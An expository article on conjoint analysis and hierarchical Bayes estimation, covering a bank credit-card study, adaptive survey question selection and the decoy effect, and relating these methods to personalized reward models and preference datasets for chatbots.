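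The output is a long list of plausible values, called draws, for every unknown. The average of a customer's draws for a part-worth estimates it, and their spread measures the uncertainty. For respondent 250, whom the researchers picked at random, the draws for a long grace period lay mostly away from zero, while those for a low annual fee were centered near it. The researchers warn that using only the averages produces overconfident predictions.

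### Customers with extreme preferences

The table gives some of the estimates. The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances in V, so they leave out differences that the demographics explain.

| Attribute level | Average part-worth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low fixed interest rate | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Low annual fee | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Long grace period | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| High rebate | 2.4 | 2.9 |
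| High credit line | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Out-of-state bank | −3.6 | 3.7 |

Tastes vary widely, and demographics explain little of the variation. Being 50 years older lowers the expected part-worth of a low interest rate by 0.85, less than a third of the standard deviation. As with car prices, the normal distribution has a similarly odd implication that about 14% of customers would prefer a high annual fee to a low one.

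The bank wanted to know how to make up for being out of state. For the average customer, a low interest rate would be enough, with a total of 4.8 − 3.6 = 1.2, and a low annual fee would be barely enough, with a total of 0.4. But people who switch banks are rarely average, so Allenby and colleagues counted the customers whose total exceeded 10. These were 4.5% of customers when the bank offered the low interest rate and 7.5% when it offered the low fee.

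The low fee does better among enthusiasts because the same customers tend to like low fees and not mind a distant bank. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance. For the low fee this gives 13.3 + 13.5 + 2 × 8.5 = 43.8, and for the low interest rate 8.0 + 13.5 + 2 × 1.9 = 25.3. Normal distributions with these variances put 7.3% and 4.0% of customers above 10, close to the study's figures. If the covariance for the low fee were zero, its share would fall to about 3%. (Allenby and colleagues give the correlation behind the 8.5 as 0.80, but the variances they print imply 0.63.)

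The exact percentages may not be reliable. A total of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1, and 17 answers are too few to demonstrate a preference that strong. The estimated number of customers with such high totals therefore depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. Some of these customers may also have high totals because their scale is large, not because their tastes are unusual.

### How much weight one person's answers get

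Hierarchical Bayes pulls each customer's part-worths towards those expected of someone like her, which statisticians call shrinkage. Rossi notes that its extent depends on how much people differ and on how much information the person has supplied. For a single part-worth, the estimate is approximately

estimate = w × (own answers' estimate) + (1 − w) × (population mean)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ² is the variance of the part-worth across the population and s² is the sampling variance of the estimate from the person's own answers.

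If the attribute differs by one unit between two options and the person chooses the first with probability p, the comparison provides p(1 − p) units of information. The maximum is 0.25, when p is 50%. Five such comparisons therefore provide at most 1.25 units, which makes the sampling variance at least 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. With a sampling variance of 0.8 and a population variance of 1, w = 1 / 1.8, so the person's own answers get about 56% of the weight. If those answers alone suggest a part-worth of 2 and the population mean is 0.5, the estimate is 1.33.

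| Comparisons | Weight of own answers, population variance 1 | Weight of own answers, population variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 11% |
| 15 | 79% | 27% |
| 50 | 93% | 56% |

When people hardly differ, even 50 answers from one person only just outweigh the population mean. Easy questions further reduce the weight on a person's own answers. If the person would choose one way 95% of the time, five comparisons carry 0.24 units of information and get 19% of the weight instead of 56%. The bank's questions partly avoided this by making customers give up one good feature to get another.

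Shrinkage also works in some cases where estimating each person separately fails. If a person picks the same feature five times out of five, a logit fitted to her answers alone gives that feature an infinite part-worth. With a population mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the most probable part-worth is about 1.2, which implies that she would pick the feature 76% of the time.

### Shorter questionnaires and more people

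Before hierarchical Bayes, a survey had to ask each person at least as many questions as there were part-worths. But respondents often tire after 15 to 20 answers, as Allenby and Rossi note in their chapter *Hierarchical Bayes Model*. In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* (1996), Lenk and colleagues randomly deleted some of each respondent's answers and estimated the model on the rest. The model still recovered individual part-worths when too few answers remained to fit a separate regression for each person. Lenk and colleagues also worked out that, when the budget is fixed and everyone rates the same products, it is better to ask more people fewer questions each if tastes differ a lot relative to the noise in the answers.

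Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about reward models. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, bound the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population. With m annotators who each make n comparisons, the main part of the bound grows with the square root of

(within / n + between) / m

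Here "within" is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, and "between" is the variance of the average loss across people. More comparisons per person reduce only the "within" term. Suppose "within" is 1, "between" is 0.2, and a developer can afford 1,000 comparisons. The expression is 0.005 with 50 annotators and 0.0012 with 1,000, so the bound is roughly halved.

The bound favors one comparison per annotator because it concerns how representative the sample is. But McFadden and Train's simulations showed that one comparison per person is a poor way to learn how tastes vary, and a developer who wants to personalize a chatbot also needs several answers from each person.

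### Groups instead of a bell curve

Market researchers have long had another way to describe a population, the finite mixture. It assumes a few groups, each with its own part-worths, and estimates a person's part-worths as an average over the groups, weighted by the probability that she belongs to each. Andrews, Ansari and Currim compared the two methods in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (2002), using simulated data for which they knew the true part-worths. In each dataset, 150 simulated consumers rated 18 or 27 products. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated part-worths for populations with two or three groups.

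| Method | All conditions | 5% noise | 35% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite mixture | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Separate model for each person | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| One model for everyone | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Hierarchical Bayes and finite mixtures did not differ statistically significantly overall, and they predicted new ratings equally well. Hierarchical Bayes did better with clean data, and finite mixtures did better with noisy data. Separate models for each person fitted the ratings best but had much larger errors in the part-worths, because they also fitted the noise. When the ratings were noisy, they did slightly worse than a single model that assumed everyone had the same tastes.

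The simulated consumers came in distinct groups with little variation inside each, which suits a finite mixture. Allenby and Rossi report that continuous distributions have described consumers better than a few groups across dozens of studies, though they are advocates of the method. A mixture of several normal distributions is a compromise between a few groups and a single bell curve. Rossi fitted one to the margarine purchases of 347 households and found that most of the coefficients did not follow a normal distribution.

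*A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* minimizes a loss function instead of sampling. Like hierarchical Bayes, its method shrinks each person's part-worths towards the population mean, but by a different amount. In simulations and on real survey data, it was more accurate overall than hierarchical Bayes with the usual vague priors. The benefit evidently comes from shrinkage in general, and using the right amount matters more than whether the method is Bayesian.

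### Which datasets record who answered

All of these methods need to know who gave which answers. Barreto and colleagues point out that an anonymous number for each annotator is enough, and that developers have this information when they collect the comparisons. Several public datasets include it:

- PRISM has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, with demographic details.
- Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced it, gives a median of 67 comparisons per person.
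- Reddit TLDR, a dataset of summaries, has few annotators but many answers from each. After removing those with fewer than 50, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, had 40 people with about 3,750 comparisons each.

By contrast, Imai and colleagues note that Anthropic HH has no demographic or subgroup labels. HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, at first contained only average ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which urges developers to release each annotator's judgments, reports that an update added the individual ratings. Several ratings of the same answer show how much people disagree about it, but they do not show what any one person likes unless an identifier links that person's ratings across answers. Even multiple ratings are not standard. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most of one dataset because those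 pairs had each been judged by only one person.

A hierarchical model can also pool information across groups other than annotators. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used one to find out how citations affect preferences between chatbot answers to scientific questions. Their main dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 usable comparisons by researchers. They fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression:

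log-odds(A chosen over B) = Xβ + Zu, with u ~ Normal(0, G)

X holds the differences between the two answers in features such as length and number of citations, and β holds the average effects of those differences. The random effects u adjust for the chatbots that wrote the answers, the subject and the type of question. The dataset covers 480 pairs of chatbots, with only about 25 comparisons for a typical pair, and the model shrinks its adjustments towards the average.

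An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of the cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Four language models also judged the answers. All four favored diverse citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, and one penalized extra citations by 12.8 points. A developer who replaced human judges with one of these models would therefore train a chatbot to cite differently. These figures are averages over all judges. The random effects do not include annotators, so the study cannot show whether some annotators like many citations and others dislike them.

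### Personalized reward models

When people disagree, a chatbot can match many more of their choices if it knows who is asking. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators preferred answer A by 1 unit and 40% preferred B by 3. A chatbot that always gives B would match 54% of choices. If it knew each user's group and gave A to the first group and B to the second, it would match 82%.

Most personalized reward models resemble the bank's model. They score an answer on several shared reward functions and add up the scores with weights that differ from user to user. The shared functions correspond to the card attributes and the weights to the part-worths, but training has to learn the functions as well as the weights. *LoRe* (2025), by Bose and colleagues, has this structure, and so does the model by Barreto and colleagues. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) adds a method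 for choosing which questions to ask each new user. Liu and colleagues connect differences among annotators to hierarchical models of paired comparisons.

They differ in what they use for the population distribution. LoRe has none beyond its shared functions, and only requires that a user's weights be positive and add up to one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights into a part common to all users and a personal deviation, and penalizes large deviations. The penalty works like a normal distribution around the common part, except that the researchers tune its width instead of estimating it. Meta Reward Modeling, by Cai and colleagues, learns common starting weights that should fit a new user as well as possible after one small training step on her comparisons. Because the step is small, her weights stay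 near the common ones.

The table compares their accuracy on users who were not in the training data with that of a single shared model.

| Method | Dataset | Data from each new user | Gain over shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM | About 3 conversations | +0.7 points |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Reddit TLDR | 50 comparisons | +1.2 points |
| LoRe | PRISM | About 3 conversations | −1.1 points |
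| LoRe | Reddit TLDR | 50 comparisons | +0.8 points |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Community Alignment | 5 comparisons | −1.2 points |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Community Alignment | Up to 50 comparisons | None |

The LoRe figures come from tests by Cai and colleagues, who report a slightly larger gain for their own method, about one point on PRISM and two on Reddit TLDR, but that version also builds on a newer pretrained reward model. Of the six rival personalized versions they tested on PRISM, only one beat the plain Bradley-Terry model on new users, by 0.3 points.

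LoRe's original results looked far better. Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code had stored the preferred answers as ordinary text and the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the reward model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. Fixing this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. The LoRe team confirmed the problem in private correspondence.

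A finite mixture has not done much better. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) sorted 21 Reddit TLDR annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, against 52.1% for a single model. All three results are close to what guessing would achieve, and one group may have been easier to predict.

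*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies the shrinkage formula above to annotators. PRISM's participants also rated answers from 0 to 100, and Raj estimated how a reward model's score translates into a rating for each of 1,394 people. Each person gets two numbers, one for how generously they rate and one for how strongly their ratings respond to the score. Shrinking both towards the population average reduced the error in predicting each person's other ratings by 8.6%, compared with 7.0% for separate estimates without shrinkage. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because someone who gives every answer ten points more still ranks the answers in the same order. Demographics were no substitute for personal estimates, since only gender, out of six characteristics, had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in generosity.

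A chatbot could also infer a user's tastes from examples of her choices placed in its input, without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that this is impossible from choices alone, and propose also recording how long people take to decide. But their proof covers only a simple one-layer network that has to turn a summary of the choices into weights by a linear rule. With enough varied comparisons, an ordinary logit fitted to one user's answers would find her weights from her choices alone.

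### Why the gains are small

Eldagla and colleagues' results show most clearly what is missing. On Community Alignment, their model beat the pretrained reward model by three points. Setting all personal deviations to zero left the accuracy unchanged, so the whole gain came from the part of the model that users share. To check that the method could detect personal tastes, they assigned opposite preferences to two halves of the PRISM users. The personal models then predicted 88% of choices correctly, compared with 57% for the shared model.

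Personal terms did not help even for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons each, so having too few answers per user does not seem to explain the result. Perhaps people mostly agree about which of two chatbot answers is better, in which case shrinkage should pull everyone's estimates close to the average. Or their tastes may differ in ways that are hard to detect in this kind of data. The bank asked all its customers about trade-offs among the same 14 variables, whereas chatbot users compare answers about whatever came up in their conversations, and a taste for short answers, for example, might matter in only a few of those conversations. The planted preferences were strong, so the test does not rule out weaker ones.

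The bank study also doesn't show how much better personal estimates should do. Allenby and colleagues report how widely tastes vary, but not how well a customer's part-worths predict answers that weren't used to fit the model.

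## Laptop bags: choosing each question from the answers so far

Hierarchical Bayes needs only a few answers per person because it also uses other people's answers. Another way to ask fewer questions is to choose each one based on the person's earlier answers, which market researchers call adaptive conjoint analysis. Anyone who pays annotators to compare chatbot answers also needs to choose comparisons carefully, because most of the possible pairs would improve the reward model very little.

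### Twenty-eight features and a tired respondent

In *History of ACA*, Johnson (2001) traces the method to a 1969 client, a maker of durable goods. The client would test a product concept, but the product manager would change the design from two handles to one before the client could report the result. So the client wanted to test every future change at once. The product had 28 features, some with five possible versions.

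Johnson gave respondents tables with the versions of one feature as rows and the versions of another as columns, and asked them to rank the cells. Pairing each feature with three others produced 42 tables, and he worried that respondents would struggle to stay attentive through all of them. Many people ranked the cells row by row, which avoided the trade-offs he wanted to measure.

Questions about two products at a time were easier, and a computer could skip most of them. Three prices and three weights give nine possible laptops, which form 36 pairs. If everyone prefers cheaper and lighter laptops, the answers to 27 of them are known in advance. The answers to two well-chosen questions from the remaining nine can sometimes determine the other seven, if the respondent makes no mistakes.

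Real studies are larger. Sawtooth Software's *The ACA/Web v6.0 Technical Paper* (2007) uses the example of a product with 12 attributes of four levels each. Fixing the zero points and the overall scale leaves 35 values to estimate, and a common rule of thumb is to collect three times as many answers, or 105.

### Johnson's adaptive interview

In the late 1970s Johnson wrote an interview program for the Apple II, and his company Sawtooth Software released it in 1985 as Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA). According to Sawtooth Software's *What Is Adaptive Conjoint Analysis?*, it became the most widely used conjoint method of the 1990s. An interview goes as follows:

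1. The respondent rates the levels of each attribute, such as four brands of computer.
2. She rates how much the difference between her best and worst level of each attribute matters to her.
3. The computer turns these ratings into rough part-worths.
4. It shows her two products that differ in two or three attributes and have nearly equal estimated utility. She marks on a scale which one she prefers and how strongly.
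5. The computer compares her answer with the one it predicted, adjusts the part-worths accordingly, and picks the next pair.

One respondent told Johnson that the interview was like a game of chess.

The designers favored near-ties in step 4 by borrowing a rule from yes-or-no choices, where a question is most useful if both answers are equally likely. Sawtooth Software's paper explains that, ideally, one would ask about whatever is most uncertain. But the program fits the graded answers by least squares, so the uncertainty depends only on which questions the respondent has seen, and her answers don't help find the most uncertain question. The designers also thought that near-ties would seem more insightful to respondents and would keep their answers away from the ends of the scale.

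### Cutting the region of possible part-worths

By around 2000, surveys had moved to the web. Toubia, Simester and colleagues observed in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* that web respondents lose patience sooner, while companies want to screen more features. Their method treats the interview as a search, choosing each question based on the answers so far.

Suppose 20 extra hours of battery life are worth between $0 and $160 to a customer. We first ask whether he would pay $80 more for them. If he would, the value lies between $80 and $160, so we next ask about $120. Five such questions narrow the range to a width of $5.

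With many attributes, the part-worths that fit the answers so far form a region with flat sides, called a polyhedron. A choice of product 1 over product 2 means that

(x₁ − x₂)·β ≥ 0

where x₁ and x₂ describe the products and β lists the part-worths. This inequality cuts the region with a plane and keeps the side that contains his choice. Toubia, Hauser and Simester, in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, choose the next plane by two main criteria. It should pass through the center of the region, so that both answers are about equally likely. An even cut always leaves half the region, whereas a cut that divides it 90 to 10 leaves 82% of it on average. The plane should also lie across the region's longest axis, because that is the direction in which the part-worths are least certain. The computer finds the two ends of this axis and builds one product to suit the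 tastes at each end. It takes the center of what remains as its estimate.

This procedure cannot recover from a mistaken answer. If the battery is worth $75 to the customer and he carelessly accepts the offer at $80, every later estimate will be above $80. In simulations, the method for choice questions beat the alternatives when respondents made few errors but not when they made many.

*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) therefore keeps the rejected side of each cut but gives it a lower weight. If people answer correctly 90% of the time, an even cut leaves 90% of the probability on the chosen side and 10% on the other, and later answers can reverse which side is more likely. In simulations, this improved results where the older method had been weak. A field experiment with more than 2,200 wine consumers in three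 countries was also encouraging, though the researchers claim only that the new methods "show promise".

### The field test

In the best-known test of the polyhedral approach, Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003) asked 330 respondents about laptop bags that varied in price ($70 or $100) and in nine optional features, including a handle, a logo and a phone pocket. Respondents gave graded answers, as in Johnson's interview. The researchers assigned them to questions chosen by the polyhedral method, by ACA, or from a fixed list that varied the features independently of one another. They compared how well each method's estimates predicted further survey answers and each person's choice of a real bag worth about $100.

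Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, report that the polyhedral questions did at least as well as ACA in this test and another by Orme and King. The bag study found a significant advantage when the polyhedral method chose almost all the questions. Orme and King used it for only a third of their questions, left the rest to ACA, and found no significant difference. Hauser and Toubia both helped develop the polyhedral method, so they are not neutral judges.

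The bag later went on the market, and the 2003 article reports that sales were consistent with the conjoint predictions. This supports the survey as a whole more than any one way of picking questions, because only one set of bags reached the market. The respondents' choice of a real bag is better evidence for comparing methods.

The method of choosing questions greatly affected the estimates. The table shows what some features were worth to the average respondent, as estimated from the answers of 88 people given the fixed list and 80 given ACA's questions.

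| Feature | Fixed questions | ACA questions |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | $15.54 | $27.91 |
| Larger size | $4.04 | $19.20 |
| Logo | $13.49 | $9.26 |
| Holder for a handheld organizer | $5.21 | −$1.29 |

A manager who could add a handle for $20 would add it based on the ACA figures but leave it out based on the others. Some of the difference must be due to chance, because the groups were small and made up of different people, but Hauser and Toubia suspected that ACA's near-ties also contributed.

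### How much one comparison can teach

The p(1 − p) units of information in the bank example were for a single attribute. Statisticians call this measure Fisher information. For a logit comparison with several attributes, it is

information = p(1 − p) × (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ

where p is the probability that the person chooses the first option. The second factor, an outer product, is a table with a row and a column for each attribute, whose entries are the products of the differences in those attributes.

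The factor p(1 − p) is larger when the choice is closer. It is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 if the person would choose one option 90% of the time, so an even question gives almost three times as much information as the lopsided one if the options differ by the same amounts in both. The differences are rarely the same, though. Two identical options also have even odds, but comparing them gives no information because every difference between them is zero.

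The headphones from the first section show how much this matters. There, 20 extra hours of battery life had a part-worth of 1.5, or 0.075 per hour if every hour counts the same. Suppose a survey offers two headphones that differ only in battery life:

| Difference in battery life | Chance of choosing the longer-lasting one | p(1 − p) | Information about the value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
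| 2 hours | 54% | 0.249 | 1 |
| 20 hours | 82% | 0.149 | 60 |
| 32 hours | 92% | 0.076 | 78 |
| 60 hours | 99% | 0.011 | 39 |

We learn as much from one question about 20 hours as from 60 questions about two hours, even though the two-hour questions split people's answers much more evenly. The most informative question is one that people answer the same way 92% of the time.

A good survey question combines even odds with large differences by setting a big advantage in one attribute against a big advantage in another. Headphones that last 30 hours and cost $100 beat those that last 10 hours and cost $50 about 62% of the time, so p(1 − p) is 0.235. But that question only measures the gap between the two part-worths. From a thousand answers, the analyst would learn that the extra battery life is worth 0.5 more than the discount, but not whether the two are worth 1.5 and 1.0 or 0.6 and 0.1. To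 learn that, the analyst also needs to ask an easier question, such as whether the respondent would take the longer battery life at the same price.

The same problem affects any questionnaire made up only of exact ties. Doubling all of a person's part-worths doesn't break any ties, so the answers can't be used to estimate how large the part-worths are relative to the noise. A person with strong preferences would answer every question at random, just like a person who doesn't care about headphones.

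For choice questions, some balance clearly helps. Hauser and Toubia cite a 1996 study by Huber and Zwerina, who balanced 11 of the 15 previously unbalanced pairs in a survey design and raised its efficiency by 33%. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia add that the most informative choice questions are nearly, but not perfectly, balanced.

With ACA's graded answers, p(1 − p) drops out of the formula. The respondent reports how much better one product is than the other, with some error. If that error is equally large for every question, a near-tie has no advantage to offset its drawback. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed list. In the bag data, response errors were also 16% larger for ACA's questions than for the fixed ones, so there is no sign that hard questions made people think more carefully.

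### Do adaptive questions bias the estimates?

Hauser and Toubia mainly argued that ACA's questions bias the part-worths, because each question depends on the errors in earlier answers. Suppose, for example, that a zipper is worth 12 points to a respondent and a pocket 10, and the computer first asks how much better the zipper is. The right answer is 2, but her answer is equally likely to be 4 points too high or 4 points too low. The computer then asks about whichever feature now looks less valuable, because that question is closer to a tie.

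If she answers 6, the pocket looks less valuable, so the computer asks about it directly. She values it at 10, which makes the zipper's estimate 10 + 6 = 16. If she answers −2, the zipper looks less valuable, so the computer asks about that instead. She values it at 12, which makes the pocket's estimate 12 + 2 = 14. On average, the estimates are 14 for the zipper and 12 for the pocket. Both are 2 points too high (17% for the zipper and 20% for the pocket). Both averages would have been correct if the computer had always asked about the pocket.

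Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. Similarly, the question that looks closest to a tie is, on average, further from one than it appears. In their simulation of a bag with ten attributes, the estimates were 18% too high for small part-worths and about 11% too high for large ones. Buyers would actually have paid $150 for a protective boot on the bag, but the estimates implied $142, so a firm that could make one for $145 would wrongly have left it out. When they kept ACA's questions but drew new random errors for the answers, the bias disappeared, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

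Differences between people bias the estimates in the other direction. Suppose half of the respondents value the zipper at 15 and the pocket at 5, the other half the reverse, and nobody makes errors. The computer asks each person directly about the feature she values less, so every direct answer is 5. The answers about the difference between zipper and pocket average zero. An analyst who fits one set of part-worths to everybody concludes that each feature is worth 5, when the true average is 10. In Hauser and Toubia's simulation with varied tastes, a pooled regression gave values 41% too low. They warned that hierarchical Bayes estimates would also be too low, because the method pulls individual estimates towards a population mean that is too low.

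Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that the problem can be ignored once the data are in, as long as the analyst relies on the likelihood, the probability of the data under each possible set of part-worths. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extend the argument to logit choices. Write X₀, X₁ and so on for the questions, d₀, d₁ and so on for the answers, and θ for the unknown preferences. The probability of a whole interview is

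P(d₀ | X₀, θ) × Q(X₁ | d₀, X₀) × P(d₁ | X₁, θ) × …

Q is the rule the computer uses to pick the next question. It depends on the earlier questions and answers but not directly on θ, since the computer has no access to the person's true preferences. Q is therefore the same for every value of θ, and leaving it out does not change which θ fits best. The analyst can treat the questions as if they were fixed in advance.

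This requires the analyst to keep all the answers. If the opening questions are missing, their answers have to be averaged out, and the probability of each answer does depend on θ, so the rest of the formula no longer gives the right estimate. Danaf and colleagues simulated 10,000 people who each chose 16 times among three travel subscriptions or none. The computer picked the first two menus at random and the others to suit the person's earlier choices. The table shows the estimated average value of access to public transit (true value 1.00) and of having any subscription (true value −0.50).

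| Menus shown so far | Transit, all answers | Transit, first two menus dropped | Any subscription, all answers | Any subscription, first two menus dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.91 | −0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.33 | −0.49 | −0.19 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.04 | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.51 | −0.42 |

Estimates that use all the answers are close to the truth from the start. Without the two random menus, the early estimates are badly wrong, because people who see a transit plan in the third menu tend to have already shown that they like transit. The error shrinks as later answers make up for the missing ones, but the last column is still off after 16 menus.

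Danaf and colleagues think Hauser and Toubia found a bias because they left out the ratings from the start of the interview, which ACA uses to choose its pairs. That probably explains part of the disagreement, but the two sides also use different standards. Hauser and Toubia ask whether an estimate is right on average, whereas the likelihood argument is that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. In my example of the zipper and the pocket, the estimates used every answer, and the average of the individual estimates was still too high.

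If all respondents shared those tastes, a model fitted to all their answers together would recover the right values, because the errors in the first answers cancel out across people. If their tastes differed, the model would also have to allow for those differences, as a mixed logit does.

Choice questions seem less vulnerable to bias than graded ones. Hauser and Toubia tested the polyhedral method for choa choice questions and found that its bias did not differ significantly from that of a fixed list, while its efficiency was 3% higher.

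### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

In machine learning, picking the examples most worth labeling is called active learning. The information formula also applies directly to the linear reward model from the first section. Each comparison gives information about only one combination of the weights, so determining all 768 weights of a model built on GPT-2 takes at least 768 comparisons, however well the pairs are chosen.

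A standard selection rule in the design of experiments is to pick the pair that most increases the determinant of the total information. Adding a pair multiplies this determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) × v

where v is the sampling variance of the estimated gap between the two scores. The rule separates two reasons for being unsure about a pair. If the model has seen many similar pairs and knows that people split evenly on them, v might be 0.1, and the product is 0.025. If it gives one answer a 90% chance but has hardly any evidence about such texts, v might be 1, and the product is 0.09. The second pair is the better buy, although a rule that looks only for near-ties would choose the first.

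The following rough calculation estimates the most labels that a search for near-ties could save. It assumes that the gaps between scores follow a normal distribution and that close pairs differ as much in content as other pairs do.

| Standard deviation of score gaps | Choices a perfect model would predict | Average p(1 − p) of random pairs | Labels saved if every pair had even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
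| 1 | 67% | 0.207 | 17% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.151 | 39% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.115 | 54% |

In the random-word experiment described earlier, the reward model predicted 72.3% of choices on familiar text. If that is near the best possible accuracy, the data fall between the first two rows, and asking only about pairs where both options are equally likely to be chosen would save between a sixth and two fifths of the labels. Larger savings would have to come from pairs that differ in ways the model has little data on.

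One way to get such pairs is to compare answers to different prompts. In experiments by Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), this helped most when answers to the same prompt were close in quality. Answers to different prompts differ more in both content and quality, so each comparison covers more of the network's numbers. But real annotators, unlike simulated ones, may find it harder to compare a recipe with a legal opinion than to compare two recipes.

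*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) discards doubtful cases instead. This makes sense when the reward model labels the new answers itself, because its labels are least useful for the pairs it cannot judge, even though those pairs are the most useful ones for a person to label.

The method most similar to Johnson's interview is the one *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses to choose each new user's questions. But choosing questions well doesn't help if people's tastes hardly differ. On Community Alignment, the personal terms in the model by Eldagla and colleagues (2026) added no accuracy, and better questions could have improved only those terms.

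Adaptive selection can also bias a reward model, and the dispute over ACA suggests that this happens when the options a person sees depend on her own tastes. If a developer picks the next pairs from everyone's answers and assigns them to annotators at random, the pairs an annotator sees don't depend on her tastes. Hauser and Toubia make the same point about surveys that adapt to a pretest instead of to the individual. The risk arises when a chatbot tailors its answers to a user and the developer later trains on her clicks. A user who likes short answers will mostly see short answers, and a model fitted only to her recent clicks would misjudge how much she likes them, just as the simulation without its first two menus overestimated the value of transit.

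Dropping comparisons because of what the annotator chose is worse, since no later analysis can correct for it without knowing the rule used to drop them. Suppose annotators choose the better of two answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.0, and a developer who regards the other 27% as mistakes deletes half of them. Annotators now choose the better answer in 84% of the remaining comparisons, and the estimated gap rises to 1.7.

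### When the answers themselves change

A laptop bag with a handle is the same product in the sixteenth question as in the first. The survey designer also knows in advance every bag the firm might make, so a question that narrows the range of part-worths helps predict demand for all of them.

A chatbot's answers change during training, so comparisons that were highly informative last month may concern mistakes it no longer makes. Its new answers may also have features that are missing from the old data, as walking to BART was, however carefully someone chose the comparisons. The selection rule can favor unfamiliar texts, but it can only choose from texts the chatbot has already written.

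The attributes also change, because the numbers the network uses to represent a text shift during training. A pair that looked informative under the old representation may not be informative under the new one. A developer who retrains the network can recompute these numbers for all the old comparisons, but can't change which pairs were compared.

A developer also has a different goal from a market researcher, who wants accurate part-worths for the whole range of products. The developer mainly needs the reward model to be right about the answers that training will push the chatbot towards, so it makes sense to save some comparisons for the later stages of training and use them on high-scoring answers from the current chatbot. In some of these pairs, the reward model will score one answer far above the other, and a rule that favored near-ties would skip them. But if the reward model has wrongly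 learned to give apologies high scores, a person should see the pairs in which the apologetic answer is far ahead.

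## Beer, cars and restaurants: the decoy effect and its replications

The models described so far assume that a product's value to a person doesn't depend on what else is on offer. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto of Duke University reported choices that contradict this assumption. When they offered people two products plus a third that almost nobody wanted, one of the original two became more popular. This decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, is the best-known context effect, meaning a change in the relative appeal of two options caused by the other options shown with them. It could affect reward models whenever annotators see more than two answers at once.

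### The third beer

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to make choices within six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each option was described by two numbers. For beer, these were the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating from a blind taste test. One beer cost $1.80 and was rated 50 out of 100, and the other cost $2.60 and was rated 70, so which is better depends on how much the drinker cares about quality.

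The researchers then added a decoy. One of the two original beers, the target, dominates it, which means that the decoy is worse on at least one attribute and better on neither. The other beer, the competitor, does not dominate it. If the $1.80 beer is the target, there are four kinds of decoy:

| Price of decoy | Quality of decoy | Compared with the $1.80 beer | Target's average gain, all products |
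|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | 40 | Same price, lower quality | 13 points |
| $1.80 | 30 | Same price, much lower quality | 13 points |
| $2.20 | 50 | Higher price, same quality | 4 points |
| $2.20 | 40 | Worse on both | 8 points |

All four decoys cost less than the $2.60 beer, so a drinker on a tight budget might prefer one of them. But nobody has a reason to prefer a decoy to the $1.80 beer, and students chose a decoy only 2% of the time.

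Across all products, the decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The gain was 16 points for television sets, 13 for cars, about 10 for restaurants and beers, 4 for film and 2 for lotteries. Results also varied a lot within products. One beer's share rose from 43% to 63% with one decoy and fell to 35% with another, and the target's share did not rise in six of the 24 comparisons. Each group that saw a decoy had only 33 to 40 students, so a single share has a standard error of about eight points, and the average is much more reliable than any one comparison.

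The effect was weaker when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 students answered again without the decoys, and the target's share was 53%, down from 56% with them. The researchers suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

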